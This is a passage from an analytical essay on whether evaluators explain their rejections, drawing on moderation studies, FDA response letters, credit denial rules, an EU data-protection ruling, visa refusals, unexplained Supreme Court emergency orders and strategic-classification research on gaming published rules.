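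In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) analysed 412 million comments from the summer of 2022. They compared people whose comments scored just above each moderation threshold with people whose comments scored just below it, because such comments are nearly identical. People broke the rules less after having a comment deleted with a warning. They also posted less at first, but their activity gradually recovered, while the improvement in their behaviour lasted longer. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on what the person who wrote it did next.

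The second result is unsurprising, because authors can't learn from a decision they don't know about. The first is harder to interpret, because deletion came with a warning and the threat of suspension. Facebook's warnings may have taught people what was prohibited, or merely scared them.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials that count against another possibility, that people behave better when they see less bad behaviour. Each trial had 100,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In the second, software hid nearly all offensive posts from half of the users, cutting their views of such posts by 95 percent. Those users visited, read and wrote about as much as before, and wrote just as many offensive posts of their own.

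These trials randomised whether readers saw the offensive posts. They didn't randomise the authors, so they don't test what an author learns from having a post hidden. But they make it somewhat more likely that Facebook's deletions worked, at least on the author, through the warning or the penalty and not just by removing offensive posts from the conversation.

### What onlookers learn

Reddit moderators often post their explanations publicly under the removed post. Public explanations could teach far more people than private ones, because each removed post has one author and possibly hundreds of other readers.

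The bystander study by Jhaver and colleagues tested this on r/AskReddit and r/science. It compared bystanders, who had commented in a thread where a moderator explained a removal in June 2022, with similar people who had commented only in other threads. The bystanders later posted more than the others, and a larger share of their posts were replies. But moderators removed their posts just as often as before, so there was no sign that they had learned the rules.

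The increase in posting may be partly an artefact of how the researchers formed the groups. They couldn't see who had read an explanation, so they counted anyone who commented in the thread. Everyone in the first group was therefore active in June 2022, while the matched people were given a randomly chosen date, and some of them may already have stopped posting by then. In that case, the first group would post more afterwards even if nobody had read the explanations.

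Shan and Qiu did find that authors improved more when they had also seen other people's posts removed. The two results are consistent if people pay attention to others' removals mainly after losing a post themselves, though nobody has tested that directly.

### Half the explanations were not about the post

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of Reddit removals, covering 11.8 million from 2021 to 2025. Despite its size, it offers little evidence on whether reasons help. The researchers found the removals by searching for messages that explained them, so the data include no unexplained removals for comparison.

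It does show what explanations usually contain. Bots sent 86 percent of them. The table lists the most common categories and what an author could do about each.

| Reason given | Share of removals | What the author could do |
|---|---|---|
| Account too new, unverified or short of karma | 50% | Wait, verify the account or earn karma elsewhere |
| Wrong format or missing parts | 17% | Correct the post and try again |
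| Outside the subreddit's rules or scope | 10% | Post something else, or somewhere else |
| Low quality | 7% | Improve it, if the message says how |
| Spam or scams | 5% | Stop |
| Harmful or illegal | 1% | Stop |

Karma is a score based on the votes a user's posts receive, so in half the cases the post itself may have been fine. Those users got a true and specific reason, but they could not learn from it how to write a better post.

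Zhou and colleagues classed authors as complying if they kept posting at about their usual rate and moderators rarely removed their later posts. By this measure, people complied more often after hearing from a bot than from a human moderator, and fewer stopped posting. The researchers suggest that people take a bot's message less personally. But an author whose post was removed because their account was too new will count as complying after a few weeks of waiting, without having learned anything. Bots also did better within each category of violation, so easy categories like this one can't explain the whole difference, although bots may still handle the simpler cases in each category.

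Longer messages were associated with more repeat violations, especially for low-quality and harmful posts, while messages that used cause-and-effect language were associated with fewer. Reasoned explanations did best for formatting violations, where the rule is clear and the correction is obvious. These correlations don't show that long messages cause repeat violations. A moderator may write more because the violation is serious or the author has a history of arguing. Most authors in every group never had another post removed.

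These studies cover millions of posts, but none of the researchers chose at random which users would get an explanation. A single subreddit could do this fairly easily by having its bot send the specific reason to a random half of the users whose posts it rejects and a bare notice to the rest.

### Rejected drugs

A company whose drug the FDA refuses learns far more than a Reddit user whose post is removed, because the agency gives the company a critique in its complete response letter.

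Even a full critique doesn't guarantee success on the next attempt, because a company may know exactly what is wrong and still need years, or another factory, to fix it. Fierce Biotech reports that the letters the FDA published in July 2026 included its third rejection of a cancer treatment from Hengrui Pharma and Elevar Therapeutics.

The comparison of 61 letters with press releases, which FDA researchers published in the *BMJ* in 2015, also shows which reasons companies tended to leave out. Pharmacy Times (2025) gives the details:

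| What the FDA's letters contained | Number | Also in the company's press release |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about whether the drug works | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new trial of safety or efficacy | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

For 11 of the letters, the company issued no press release. Companies were fairly willing to say they needed a new trial, perhaps because investors would notice the delay and cost anyway. They were much less willing to disclose the finding that made the trial necessary, which is the part another company could have used.

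When the FDA announced the first batch of letters, its commissioner, Marty Makary, said drug developers had been playing "a guessing game". The agency also said companies kept making similar mistakes because nobody shared the lessons of failed applications.

The first batch of 200 letters added less than the announcement suggested. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*, point out that the vast majority were already public, in the files that the FDA releases when it approves a drug. The main change is that the letters are easier to find. Readers previously had to look for them product by product, but the FDA has now put them in one database (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*).

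These letters were also an unrepresentative sample, because the agency later approved every one of the drugs. A rival who read no others would see only objections that companies had overcome. The 89 letters that followed in September 2025 were more informative in this respect, because they concerned pending or withdrawn applications.

A company can find out why the FDA objected to a rival's clinical trial, but usually not why it objected to the rival's manufacturing. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) reports that the agency left most of its clinical and statistical objections readable but blacked out most of its objections to product quality, since these tend to reveal how a company makes its drug.

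Lawyers and investors may have reacted faster than drug developers. *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), a client note from the law firm Debevoise, warns that shareholders can now compare a company's statements with the agency's letter and cite any discrepancy in a lawsuit. In BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, an observer named Baral says companies seem to be disclosing more, though she had not seen a formal analysis. One company, Disc, published the FDA's letter alongside its own announcement of the rejection.

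Companies have objections too. The petition that led to the pause in April 2026 complained that they had too little say in what the agency released and that the agency had failed to black out some confidential details (*FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters*, Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

*Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) reports that legal scholars have also argued for treating non-approvals as a source of knowledge. It is reasonable to hope that other companies will avoid the mistakes described in published letters, but it is too early to know whether they will, because a trial designed with the help of a letter from July 2025 may not produce an application for years. A proper test would compare how often the same deficiency recurs in applications planned before and after publication.

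### Refused credit

Lenders in the United States must also give reasons, but they deal with millions of people who may never apply again. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons, although the lender may wait to be asked. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low.

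That rules out the least informative form letters. An applicant who is told "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" can ask for a smaller loan. But under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short or how long would have been enough. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

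With a scoring system, even the main reason can depend on the method used to choose it. The commentary accepts several methods. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average among all applicants. In the following invented case, the two methods give different main reasons.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
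|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 14 | 22 |
| Credit history | 12 | 20 | 21 |

The applicant scores 4 points lower on income and 8 lower on credit history than people who narrowly passed, so credit history is the main reason for the refusal. Compared with everyone, the applicant is 12 points short on income and 9 short on credit history, which makes income the main reason. Both answers are true, but the first is more useful to someone who wants to pass next time because it measures the distance to people near the pass mark.

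Machine learning makes this harder, since a model may use hundreds of factors that interact. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rules, stated that a lender can't excuse itself from giving specific reasons because its algorithm is too complex to understand. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on its sample form if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit because of where they shop would probably need to say more than "purchasing history".

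The bureau can easily withdraw guidance like this, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. But the circulars only interpreted the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. A lender that uses machine learning therefore has to give specific reasons whether or not the circulars are in force.

The required notices are therefore more informative than boilerplate but less informative than a critique. An applicant usually gets a true reason, and if the lender relied on a credit report, a separate law lets the applicant obtain a free copy and dispute any errors. The chance to dispute errors may be the most valuable part, because an applicant can correct a false record much faster than they can raise a low income. Other applicants learn nothing, since each notice goes to one person.

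The credit rules differ from the FDA's letters partly in purpose. The FDA expects the company to come back with a better application, which the agency itself will have to review. Congress wrote the credit rules largely to expose discrimination, and a list of factors can do that without giving much help to someone who plans to apply again.

### A phone contract in Austria

European law goes further in one respect, by requiring an explanation that the person can understand. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that the customer wasn't creditworthy enough.

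The customer asked the agency how it had reached that result. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency supplied some information, but it contradicted the refusal. The Austrian court handling the case noted that the information indicated particularly good credit.

The Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. Few phone customers could interpret the complete algorithm, so a good summary would be more useful to them.

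The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For instance, the agency might say that the customer would have passed with two more years at the same address. This is close to a suggested correction, and much more useful than the words "length of residence".

Telling a customer what change would have let them pass could still mislead them. Two years at the same address might change the score today but not after the agency updates its model. The customer might also have passed by changing any of several other things, so an agency that names only one has considerable freedom to choose which.

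If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to submit the information to a regulator or court. The judges in MediaOne's case also read material the company couldn't see, but here the regulator or court reads the disputed information to decide how much the customer may see, and the agency can't simply refuse to explain.

The right is also limited in practice because the customer has to ask for an explanation, and this one had to go through a data protection authority and several courts over a cheap phone contract. Most people would try another phone company instead. The judgment may help such people more than it helped this customer if agencies prepare clearer explanations in advance to avoid similar cases.

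### Refused a visa

When the United States refuses a visa, the official must normally tell the applicant which provision of the law makes them ineligible. Congress exempted refusals on criminal and security grounds from this requirement.

Luis Asencio-Cordero, a Salvadoran married to the American lawyer Sandra Muñoz, applied for an immigrant visa in San Salvador. In December 2015 a consular officer refused him, citing a provision that covers people likely to engage in "any other unlawful activity" in the United States. The couple received no other reason. The provision could refer to almost any crime, and the officer didn't name the crime or the evidence.

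The couple guessed that the officer had taken Asencio-Cordero's tattoos as a sign that he belonged to the gang MS-13. They sent evidence that the tattoos had nothing to do with gangs, but the consulate did not reverse the refusal. Muñoz then sued. Nearly three years after the decision, the State Department disclosed in court that the officer did believe Asencio-Cordero belonged to MS-13, based on an interview, a criminal review and the tattoos.

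In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled against Muñoz. It held that a citizen has no fundamental right to have a foreign spouse admitted to the country, so the Constitution did not entitle her to a fuller explanation. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the outcome, but on the ground that the government had by then told her what she wanted to know.

The couple learned that they had guessed correctly, unlike the fellowship applicants who searched their proposals for forbidden words. But their guess hadn't helped them much at the consulate. Although they could send evidence about the tattoos, they couldn't find out whether the officer had disbelieved it or had accepted it and still had other grounds for the refusal.

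## How do agencies and lower courts follow a ruling that gives no reasons?

Agencies and judges can also receive unexplained refusals. The US Supreme Court often suspends an agency's rule or a lower court's order in a few lines, without saying what was wrong with it. The agency may still have to regulate the same industry, and the judge may have to rule again in the same case a few months later. Federal agencies must usually give reasons when they deny a request, but the Court does not have to.

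### What an emergency request asks for

These orders come from the emergency docket, also called the interim docket or the shadow docket. Typically, a judge has blocked a government policy while a lawsuit over it continues. The government asks an appeals court for a stay, which would suspend the judge's order, and then asks the Supreme Court if the appeals court refuses. Opponents of a regulation can also ask for a stay of the regulation itself.

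Wermiel writes in *Out of the shadows* that the request goes first to the justice who handles that part of the country. In important cases, that justice refers it to all nine. They sometimes discuss it in person but often exchange memos instead. They usually hear no oral argument, and they can issue the order at any time.

Davis's *What the New York Times got wrong* sets out four questions the justices ask when deciding whether to grant a stay: whether the Court is reasonably likely to take the case, whether there is a fair prospect that it will reverse the decision below, whether the applicant will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and which side would suffer more from losing for now. In a one-line order, the justices don't answer these questions separately.

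### How often the Court gives no reasons

The table shows how many emergency requests the full Court has ruled on. The figures come from Vladeck's *182. Closing the Book on OT2024* (2025) and *255. Closing the Book on OT2025* (2026).

| Term beginning in October | Rulings | Requests granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 76 | 8 |
| 2023 | 122 | 15 |
| 2024 | 140 | 31 |
| 2025 | 133 | 21 |

Many of these are last-minute requests to stop executions. ProPublica excluded those and procedural requests, and counted 63 emergency rulings in the term that began in October 2024. The Court decided 56 cases by signed opinion after argument that term. The justices made only 17 percent of their emergency votes public over the two decades ProPublica studied.

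Davis reports in *Introducing the Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack* that written opinions accompanied 31 percent of the substantive requests in the 2024 term, up from almost none in 2015 to 2017. But an opinion can come from a single dissenter, so the majority may have explained its decisions less often than that.

The majority's record is clearer for requests that it granted to the Trump administration. In ten weeks of 2025, it granted seven without any explanation and about as many with at least a little, according to Vladeck's tally in Reader Supported News' *Supreme Court Keeps Ruling in Trump's Favor, but Doesn't Say Why*. The Brennan Center's *The Supreme Court Is Moving More Cases into the Shadows* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the Court had ruled on 28 of the administration's requests and sided with it at least partly in 75 percent. The Brennan Center's earlier analysis, *Supreme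 Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (2026), found that these rulings usually came with little or no explanation.

### The order that stopped the Clean Power Plan

In October 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed the Clean Power Plan. Until then, no federal rule had capped the carbon that power plants already in operation could emit. The plan required states to cut these emissions to 32 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. Twenty-seven states and a number of companies sued. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the plan while it heard the case, so the challengers asked the Supreme Court to suspend it. On 9 February 2016 the Court suspended the plan by five votes to four and gave no reasons.

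The EPA knew it could not enforce the plan during the lawsuit, and it could infer that five justices saw a fair chance of striking the plan down. But it could not tell what a better plan would look like.

The order fits two explanations, which would have called for different responses from the EPA. If the five justices worried mainly that power companies would spend billions on compliance before any court had decided whether the plan was lawful, the EPA could have written a similar plan with later deadlines. But if they thought that Congress had never given the agency this much power, no timetable would have saved the plan, and the EPA would have needed a much narrower one.

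The EPA had few earlier orders to compare this order with, because the Court had never halted such a major regulation before an appeals court ruled on it. But the Court had already issued unexplained interim orders on abortion and same-sex marriage in 2014, as Goldsmith (2026) points out in *The NYT and the 'Shadow Papers'*.

The Court gave its reasons more than six years later, in June 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*. It held that the EPA had claimed more power than Congress had given it, so later deadlines would not have been enough. The Court relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance.

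By then the plan was long defunct, and Doniger notes in *New York Times Shadow Docket Papers Show Flimsy Foundations* that it never took effect. Two of the five justices who had voted for the stay, Antonin Scalia and Anthony Kennedy, had left the Court. The 2022 opinion is therefore good evidence of what the law now requires, but weaker evidence of why the Court granted the stay in 2016.

### The memos behind the order

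Better evidence came in April 2026, when Jodi Kantor and Adam Liptak of the *New York Times* published memos the justices had exchanged over a five-day period before the order.

Chief Justice John Roberts argued for the stay. According to Davis, he cited estimates that the plan could cost as much as $480 billion, and warned that companies could not undo their compliance if the Court later found the plan unlawful. ProPublica reports that the conservative justices expected the Court to overturn the plan eventually. Justice Elena Kagan objected that second-guessing the appeals court at this stage would be unprecedented. Justice Stephen Breyer suggested refusing the stay but letting the applicants come back if circumstances changed.

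An EPA lawyer who had Roberts's memo in 2016 would have known that both the cost and the agency's legal power were at issue, which is far more than the order revealed. But the memo gives only one justice's argument, and the stay needed five votes. Nobody has established whether Scalia or Clarence Thomas also wrote memos. Davis read Justice John Paul Stevens's papers and found that each participating justice had sent at least a sentence in every emergency case she examined. The published set of memos is therefore probably incomplete, and Davis concludes that it does not settle why the Court granted the stay.

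Kantor and Liptak present the order as a break with the Court's careful habits. Davis disagrees because the Stevens papers show the same quick exchanges years earlier. In *The Non-Scandalous Clean Power Plan Memos*, Baude (2026) finds nothing particularly scandalous in the memos but accepts that the order looks like a turning point in hindsight. The EPA had only the order in 2016, so none of this would have helped it.

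### Protected status for Venezuelans

A judge is less able than an agency to wait for reasons, because the case is still pending. Edward Chen, a federal judge in California, had to rule on the same dispute both before and after an unexplained Supreme Court order.

The case concerned Temporary Protected Status, which lets people from countries in crisis live and work in the United States. Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, tried to end it for a large group of Venezuelans, and some of them sued in February 2025. On 31 March Chen found that she had probably broken both the law on how agencies make decisions and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. He temporarily blocked her decision.

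The Supreme Court stayed his order on 19 May with a six-sentence order, which García Hernández examines in *Orders without reasons*. Most of the sentences describe the procedure in wording the Court also uses in other cases. One notes that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have refused the request. Only one concerns the dispute itself, and it leaves the Venezuelans free to pursue certain legal challenges.

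Over the summer the Court told lower judges to take such orders seriously. In July, in *Trump v. Boyle*, it let the president remove members of a consumer safety agency because an earlier emergency order about similar officials "squarely controlled" the case. It explained that interim orders do not settle the law for good, but they "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases". This means a judge deciding whether to block a policy during a lawsuit should look at what the Court did in similar lawsuits.

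In August, Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, accused another judge of disregarding an emergency order. Lower court judges may disagree with the Court's decisions, he wrote, "but they are never free to defy them". Gorsuch also wrote that lower courts are bound by a decision's reasoning, which doesn't help a judge who receives an order without any. A few weeks later, Justice Sonia Sotomayor said on television that an unexplained emergency order "doesn't control".

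Chen ruled again in September. He noted that the Supreme Court "did not provide any specific rationale" but had allowed the challenge to proceed. In a 69-page ruling, he reviewed how Noem had reached her decision and found that she had broken the law. Earlier he had found only that she probably had. The appeals court declined to suspend the new ruling.

The government went back to the Supreme Court. Its lawyer, D. John Sauer, argued that there was "no need for speculation" about the May order, because the justices had evidently concluded that the government was likely to win. On 3 October the Court granted a second stay. It said the legal arguments and the harms to each side had generally not changed since May, so the same result was appropriate.

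As Vladeck points out, the May order had not analysed those arguments or harms, so the second order referred Chen back to reasons that the Court had never given. He learned that a fuller record and a firmer finding weren't enough to change the result, but he still couldn't tell which of his conclusions, if any, the majority rejected. The majority might have thought that Noem followed the law, or only that the government would suffer more than the Venezuelans if it had to wait.

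### A rule for reading unexplained orders

In *A Response to The Foreshadow Docket*, Trevor McFadden and Vetan Kapoor defend a rule for how much weight each kind of order should carry. McFadden is a federal trial judge who has to follow these orders, and Kapoor works for the Justice Department, which often asks for them.

| What the Supreme Court does | What lower courts must follow |
|---|---|
| Grants the request, with a majority opinion | The opinion |
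| Grants the request, with no majority opinion | Only what the Court must have decided in order to grant it |
| Denies the request without reasons | Almost nothing |

Unexplained denials carry less weight than unexplained grants because an application can be denied for more reasons. If an applicant has to satisfy the justices on all four questions, a grant means they answered yes to every one, while a denial is consistent with any of the 15 other combinations of answers. For example, the justices may have denied an application because they thought the case was too minor to take, even though they agreed with the applicant about the law. Even after a grant, it may be unclear which legal argument persuaded them.

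Under this rule, the 2016 order decided very little beyond the fate of one plan. The EPA could not be sure which questions the justices had asked. McFadden and Kapoor note that the Court described its test in several ways, some of them conflicting, until 2024, when it confirmed that it uses the same factors as other courts. The rule would have stopped a lower court from reading the major questions doctrine into the order, but it could not have given the EPA guidance on how to write a lawful plan.

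The protected-status case is harder. Chen's first order had two legal grounds, each sufficient to support it, so if the Supreme Court granted the stay because it thought the government would win, it must have doubted both. McFadden and Kapoor accept that new facts can distinguish a later ruling from a preliminary one, so their rule seems to leave Chen free to reach a final decision on a fuller record. But whether that decision should take effect during an appeal is much closer to the question the Court had answered in May. On this reading, the appeals court's refusal to suspend the ruling was harder to justify than the ruling itself.

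The law professor Bert Huang would give these orders less weight. He regards an emergency ruling as a guess about what the law will turn out to be, with no more force than a draft opinion. In his view, a judge making a final decision could set it aside and apply existing precedent, as Chen did. But a judge deciding whether to grant a stay while the losing side asks the Supreme Court to hear its case should not ignore what the justices did in a parallel case. McFadden and Kapoor reply that some emergency rulings are the Court's final decision on an issue, for example when an election takes place before the full case ends.

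They also report that, outside death penalty cases, stays have predicted the final outcome almost every time. An unexplained grant may therefore be a good predictor of who will win, even though it reveals little about why. In one exception, in early 2022, the Court stayed without a majority opinion an order that would have made Alabama redraw its voting districts. Kavanaugh wrote separately that the order had come too close to an election. A year later the Court upheld the lower court's decision, so anyone who had read the stay as a ruling on voting rights would have been wrong.

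### The case for waiting

Kavanaugh has given the main defence of leaving out reasons. In a 2024 case he warned that a written opinion at this stage can create a "lock-in effect", in which lower courts treat the justices' first impression as settled law and stop analysing the question themselves. The Supreme Court would then lose the benefit of their different answers. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the same danger in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026).

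Lower courts sometimes rely on the Supreme Court's emergency opinions in later cases. In 2021 the Court issued a short emergency opinion in *Tandon v. Newsom*, a dispute about religious gatherings in California during the pandemic. The opinion stated a general rule that the government needs an exceptionally strong justification for treating religious activity worse than any comparable secular activity. Two years later, a federal appeals court used that rule to decide whether a school district could withdraw recognition from a Christian student club. Another emergency opinion, from 2006, warned courts against changing voting procedures shortly before an election. By October 2025, 490 later cases had cited it.

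Deciding first and explaining later has its own danger. During the Second World War, the Supreme Court upheld a military trial of German saboteurs within three days of a lower court's ruling, and published its opinion three months later. Most of the men had been executed by then, so if the justices had found a flaw in their reasoning while writing the opinion, it would have been too late to save those men.

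A reason covers more cases than a verdict does, as with the editor who rejected anything clichéd. This makes reasons useful to a learner, but it also causes Kavanaugh's worry. A lower-court judge can apply the Supreme Court's reason to cases the justices have never seen, including some they might have decided differently after full argument.

But withholding reasons no longer avoids lock-in, if it ever did. Under *Boyle*, lower courts must take account of the result when they decide similar cases, and the October order treated an unexplained result as a good enough basis for the next one. Kavanaugh himself wrote in June 2025 that interim decisions on major policies will often be "a form of precedent". A result without reasons probably binds fewer cases than a reason would, because judges can apply it safely only where the facts are nearly the same. They also have to guess which facts matter.

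The defence is weakest when full argument will come too late. In June 2025, the Court lifted a lower court's order protecting eight men whom the government wanted to send to South Sudan. The majority gave no reasons, and the government deported the men.

### Complaints from below

Kagan told a meeting of judges and lawyers in July 2025 that the Court has a "real responsibility to explain things better" (Simon and Totenberg, 2025, *A look at the responsibility of the SCOTUS in explaining cases*). One federal judge, speaking anonymously to NBC News, asked for "well-reasoned, bright-line guidance". After Gorsuch's rebuke, other judges told the *New York Times* that it had been unclear whether emergency orders counted as precedent.

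In September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended limits on immigration stops in Los Angeles without a majority opinion. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the trial judge would not know whether the problem was the plaintiffs' right to sue, their legal claim or the breadth of the order. The reason matters because a judge could narrow an order that was too broad, but could do nothing for plaintiffs who had no right to sue.

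Kavanaugh did explain his own vote in that case, over several pages. McFadden and Kapoor see this as a possible compromise, since one justice can write quickly and the opinion doesn't bind anyone. But a judge who follows the opinion may be adopting a view that the other justices in the majority don't share.

An official may also read too much into an unexplained order. The Court gave no reasons when it allowed the government to dismiss Department of Education staff while a lawsuit continued, but the education secretary, Linda McMahon, announced that it had "confirmed" the president's "ultimate authority" to proceed. The Brennan Center thinks that was almost certainly not the basis for the order, because most of the issues before the Court were procedural.

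Even the immediate effect of an order can confuse people. In September 2026, the Supreme Court froze (stayed) a lower court's ruling about Missouri's voting districts, using standard wording. Vladeck (2026) found in *249. The Language of Supreme Court Stays* that many people online misunderstood what the order had done and whether the lawsuit was over. He explains that the Court has at least four standard wordings for a stay, all with basically the same meaning.

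The Brennan Center argues that the Court could give reasons and label them preliminary. McFadden and Kapoor suggest that a majority could declare that nothing in an order is precedent. Either approach would reduce the risk of lock-in. But lower courts might well follow the reasons anyway, because those reasons would be the best available guide to what the justices think.

A bill in Congress, the Shadow Docket Sunlight Act, would require the Court to publish its reasons and each justice's vote when it rules on many of these requests. The version that the Congressional Research Service describes would require "a written explanation of reasons", but the Court could argue that the two sentences it gave in the Venezuelans' case in October were enough.

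## Why do evaluators withhold reasons, and what does silence cost them?

Journals, lenders and websites withhold reasons because reasons take time to write, and because rejected applicants can dispute them, sue over them or use them to cheat. Some also have a reason they would rather not admit. Justice Kavanaugh's worry that early reasons can bind lower courts too soon hardly applies to these evaluators.

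### Time, lawsuits and arguments

At IJCAI 2020, the average senior reviewer had 38 papers and three to six hours to judge them. Spending two minutes explaining each vote would have added about an hour and a quarter. Several people voted on each paper, but only one would have had to write the explanation, so explaining all 2,191 summary rejections would have taken about 73 hours across the whole conference. Lack of time is therefore a weak excuse for giving no reasons at all, though it is a good one for not writing a full report.

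A written reason also gives a rejected applicant something to challenge in court. The Indian government lost the MediaOne case after the Supreme Court examined its reasons. Silence protects an evaluator most when the reasons are bad, so legal protection is a poor argument for silence to anyone but the evaluator. A careful evaluator may still fear a lawsuit over one clumsy sentence, and a standard list of reasons, like the one US lenders use, probably reduces that risk. Where the law requires reasons, withholding them also creates legal risk.

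Giving reasons can also start arguments. IJCAI's organisers ruled out appeals in advance. If one in ten of the summarily rejected authors had disputed a stated reason, the organisers would have had about 220 complaints to answer. But some of those authors would have been right, like those whose papers an area chair wrongly rejected for lacking an evaluation. Explanations may also prevent arguments, since the Reddit users who received one were more likely to think the removal of their post was fair.

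### Reasons that are not the real ones

An evaluator may give a reason that had little to do with the decision. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) describe experiments with serving Chinese judges. They confirmed earlier findings that legally irrelevant facts can sway a verdict, and also found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify the biased result.

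When the stated reason for a rejection isn't the real one, an applicant who trusts it will correct something that made no difference, and might do better with a rejection that gives no reason. Evaluators can give a wrong reason without being dishonest. A reviewer who dislikes a paper after ten minutes may not know why, and may write "lack of novelty" because it is easy to say and hard to disprove.

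This is a reason to distrust explanations, but it doesn't make silence much better, because a bare refusal gives an applicant nothing to test. An applicant who is given a reason can test it by fixing the fault and applying again. If the evaluator then refuses on a new ground that also applied to the first application, the applicant has good cause to doubt the original reason.

### Gaming a known rule

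The most serious argument for withholding reasons is that people who know a rule will game it by changing what the rule measures without changing what the evaluator cares about.

Colombia used a score to decide which households qualified for social welfare programmes. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that when local officials received the formula, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility threshold. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that the manipulation corresponded to 7 percent of the country's health and social security budget.

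Computer scientists study the problem under the name strategic classification, after *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Hardt and colleagues. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, describe the model as a game with two moves. The evaluator commits to a rule f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Each applicant, whose true features are x, then presents whatever features u maximise

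f(u) − c(x, u)

where c is the cost of changing x into u. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so an applicant will change their features if that gets them accepted and costs less than 2.

Suppose 100 people ask a bank for a loan, one at each credit score from 1 to 100. Those with 60 or more will repay. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, for instance by holding several credit cards. Each is willing to raise their score by up to 10 points if they expect that to get them the loan.

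If the bank publishes a cutoff of 60, the people with scores from 50 to 59 raise them to 60, and the bank makes ten bad loans. If it publishes a cutoff of 70 instead, the people with scores from 60 to 69 raise them to 70, while the person at 59 can reach only 69. Every decision is then correct, but ten good customers have had to raise their scores by a total of 55 points to get loans they would have repaid anyway.

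Secrecy would work better still if people didn't guess at the rule, but they do. If nobody had any idea of it, nobody would buy points, and the bank could use a cutoff of 60 without making any mistakes.

| Real cutoff | What applicants believe | Wrong decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60, published | 60 | 10 |
| 60, secret | Nothing, so they change nothing | 0 |
| 70, published | 70 | 0 |
| 70, secret | 69 | 10 |
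| 70, secret | 71 | 1 |
| 70, secret | 75 | 5 |

If applicants believe the cutoff is 69 when it is actually 70, those with scores from 60 to 68 raise them to 69, and the one already at 69 does nothing. The bank rejects all ten, although all ten would have repaid their loans. If applicants believe the cutoff is 75, those from 60 to 64 give up because they can't reach it, and those from 70 to 74 raise their scores unnecessarily.

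### When hiding the rule makes decisions worse

Ghalme and colleagues compare the same rule hidden and published, and call the difference the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate with the rule hidden − error rate with the rule published

In the table, the bank does 10 percentage points worse when a guess is one point too low. Secrecy can also help the bank, which avoids ten bad loans by hiding the cutoff of 60 from people who know nothing.

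Ghalme and colleagues prove that, in their model, hiding a rule makes decisions worse whenever it changes more than twice as many outcomes as the published rule gets wrong. Hiding the rule can change an outcome only from acceptance to rejection. Some of these changes correct the published rule's mistakes, and the rest are new mistakes. If the published rule gets 4 applicants in 100 wrong and hiding it changes 10 outcomes, at most 4 of the changes are corrections and at least 6 are new mistakes, so the total rises from 4 mistakes to at least 6.

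The researchers tested this on 20,222 real loan applications from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other, but simulated how applicants would respond. Each simulated applicant saw the bank's decisions on some other applications, inferred a rule from them and changed their own application to suit. Hiding the rule raised the bank's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few decisions, and by about 4 when they saw 4,096. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it agreed with Prosper's own risk rating, so the figures don't show how many more borrowers would have defaulted.

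The bank loses because it designed its rule for applicants who know the rule. It can predict how they will respond to a published cutoff, but not to a rumour about one. Ghalme and colleagues show that the bank could again learn a good rule if it knew exactly what applicants would believe about the rule, though they consider this unrealistic.

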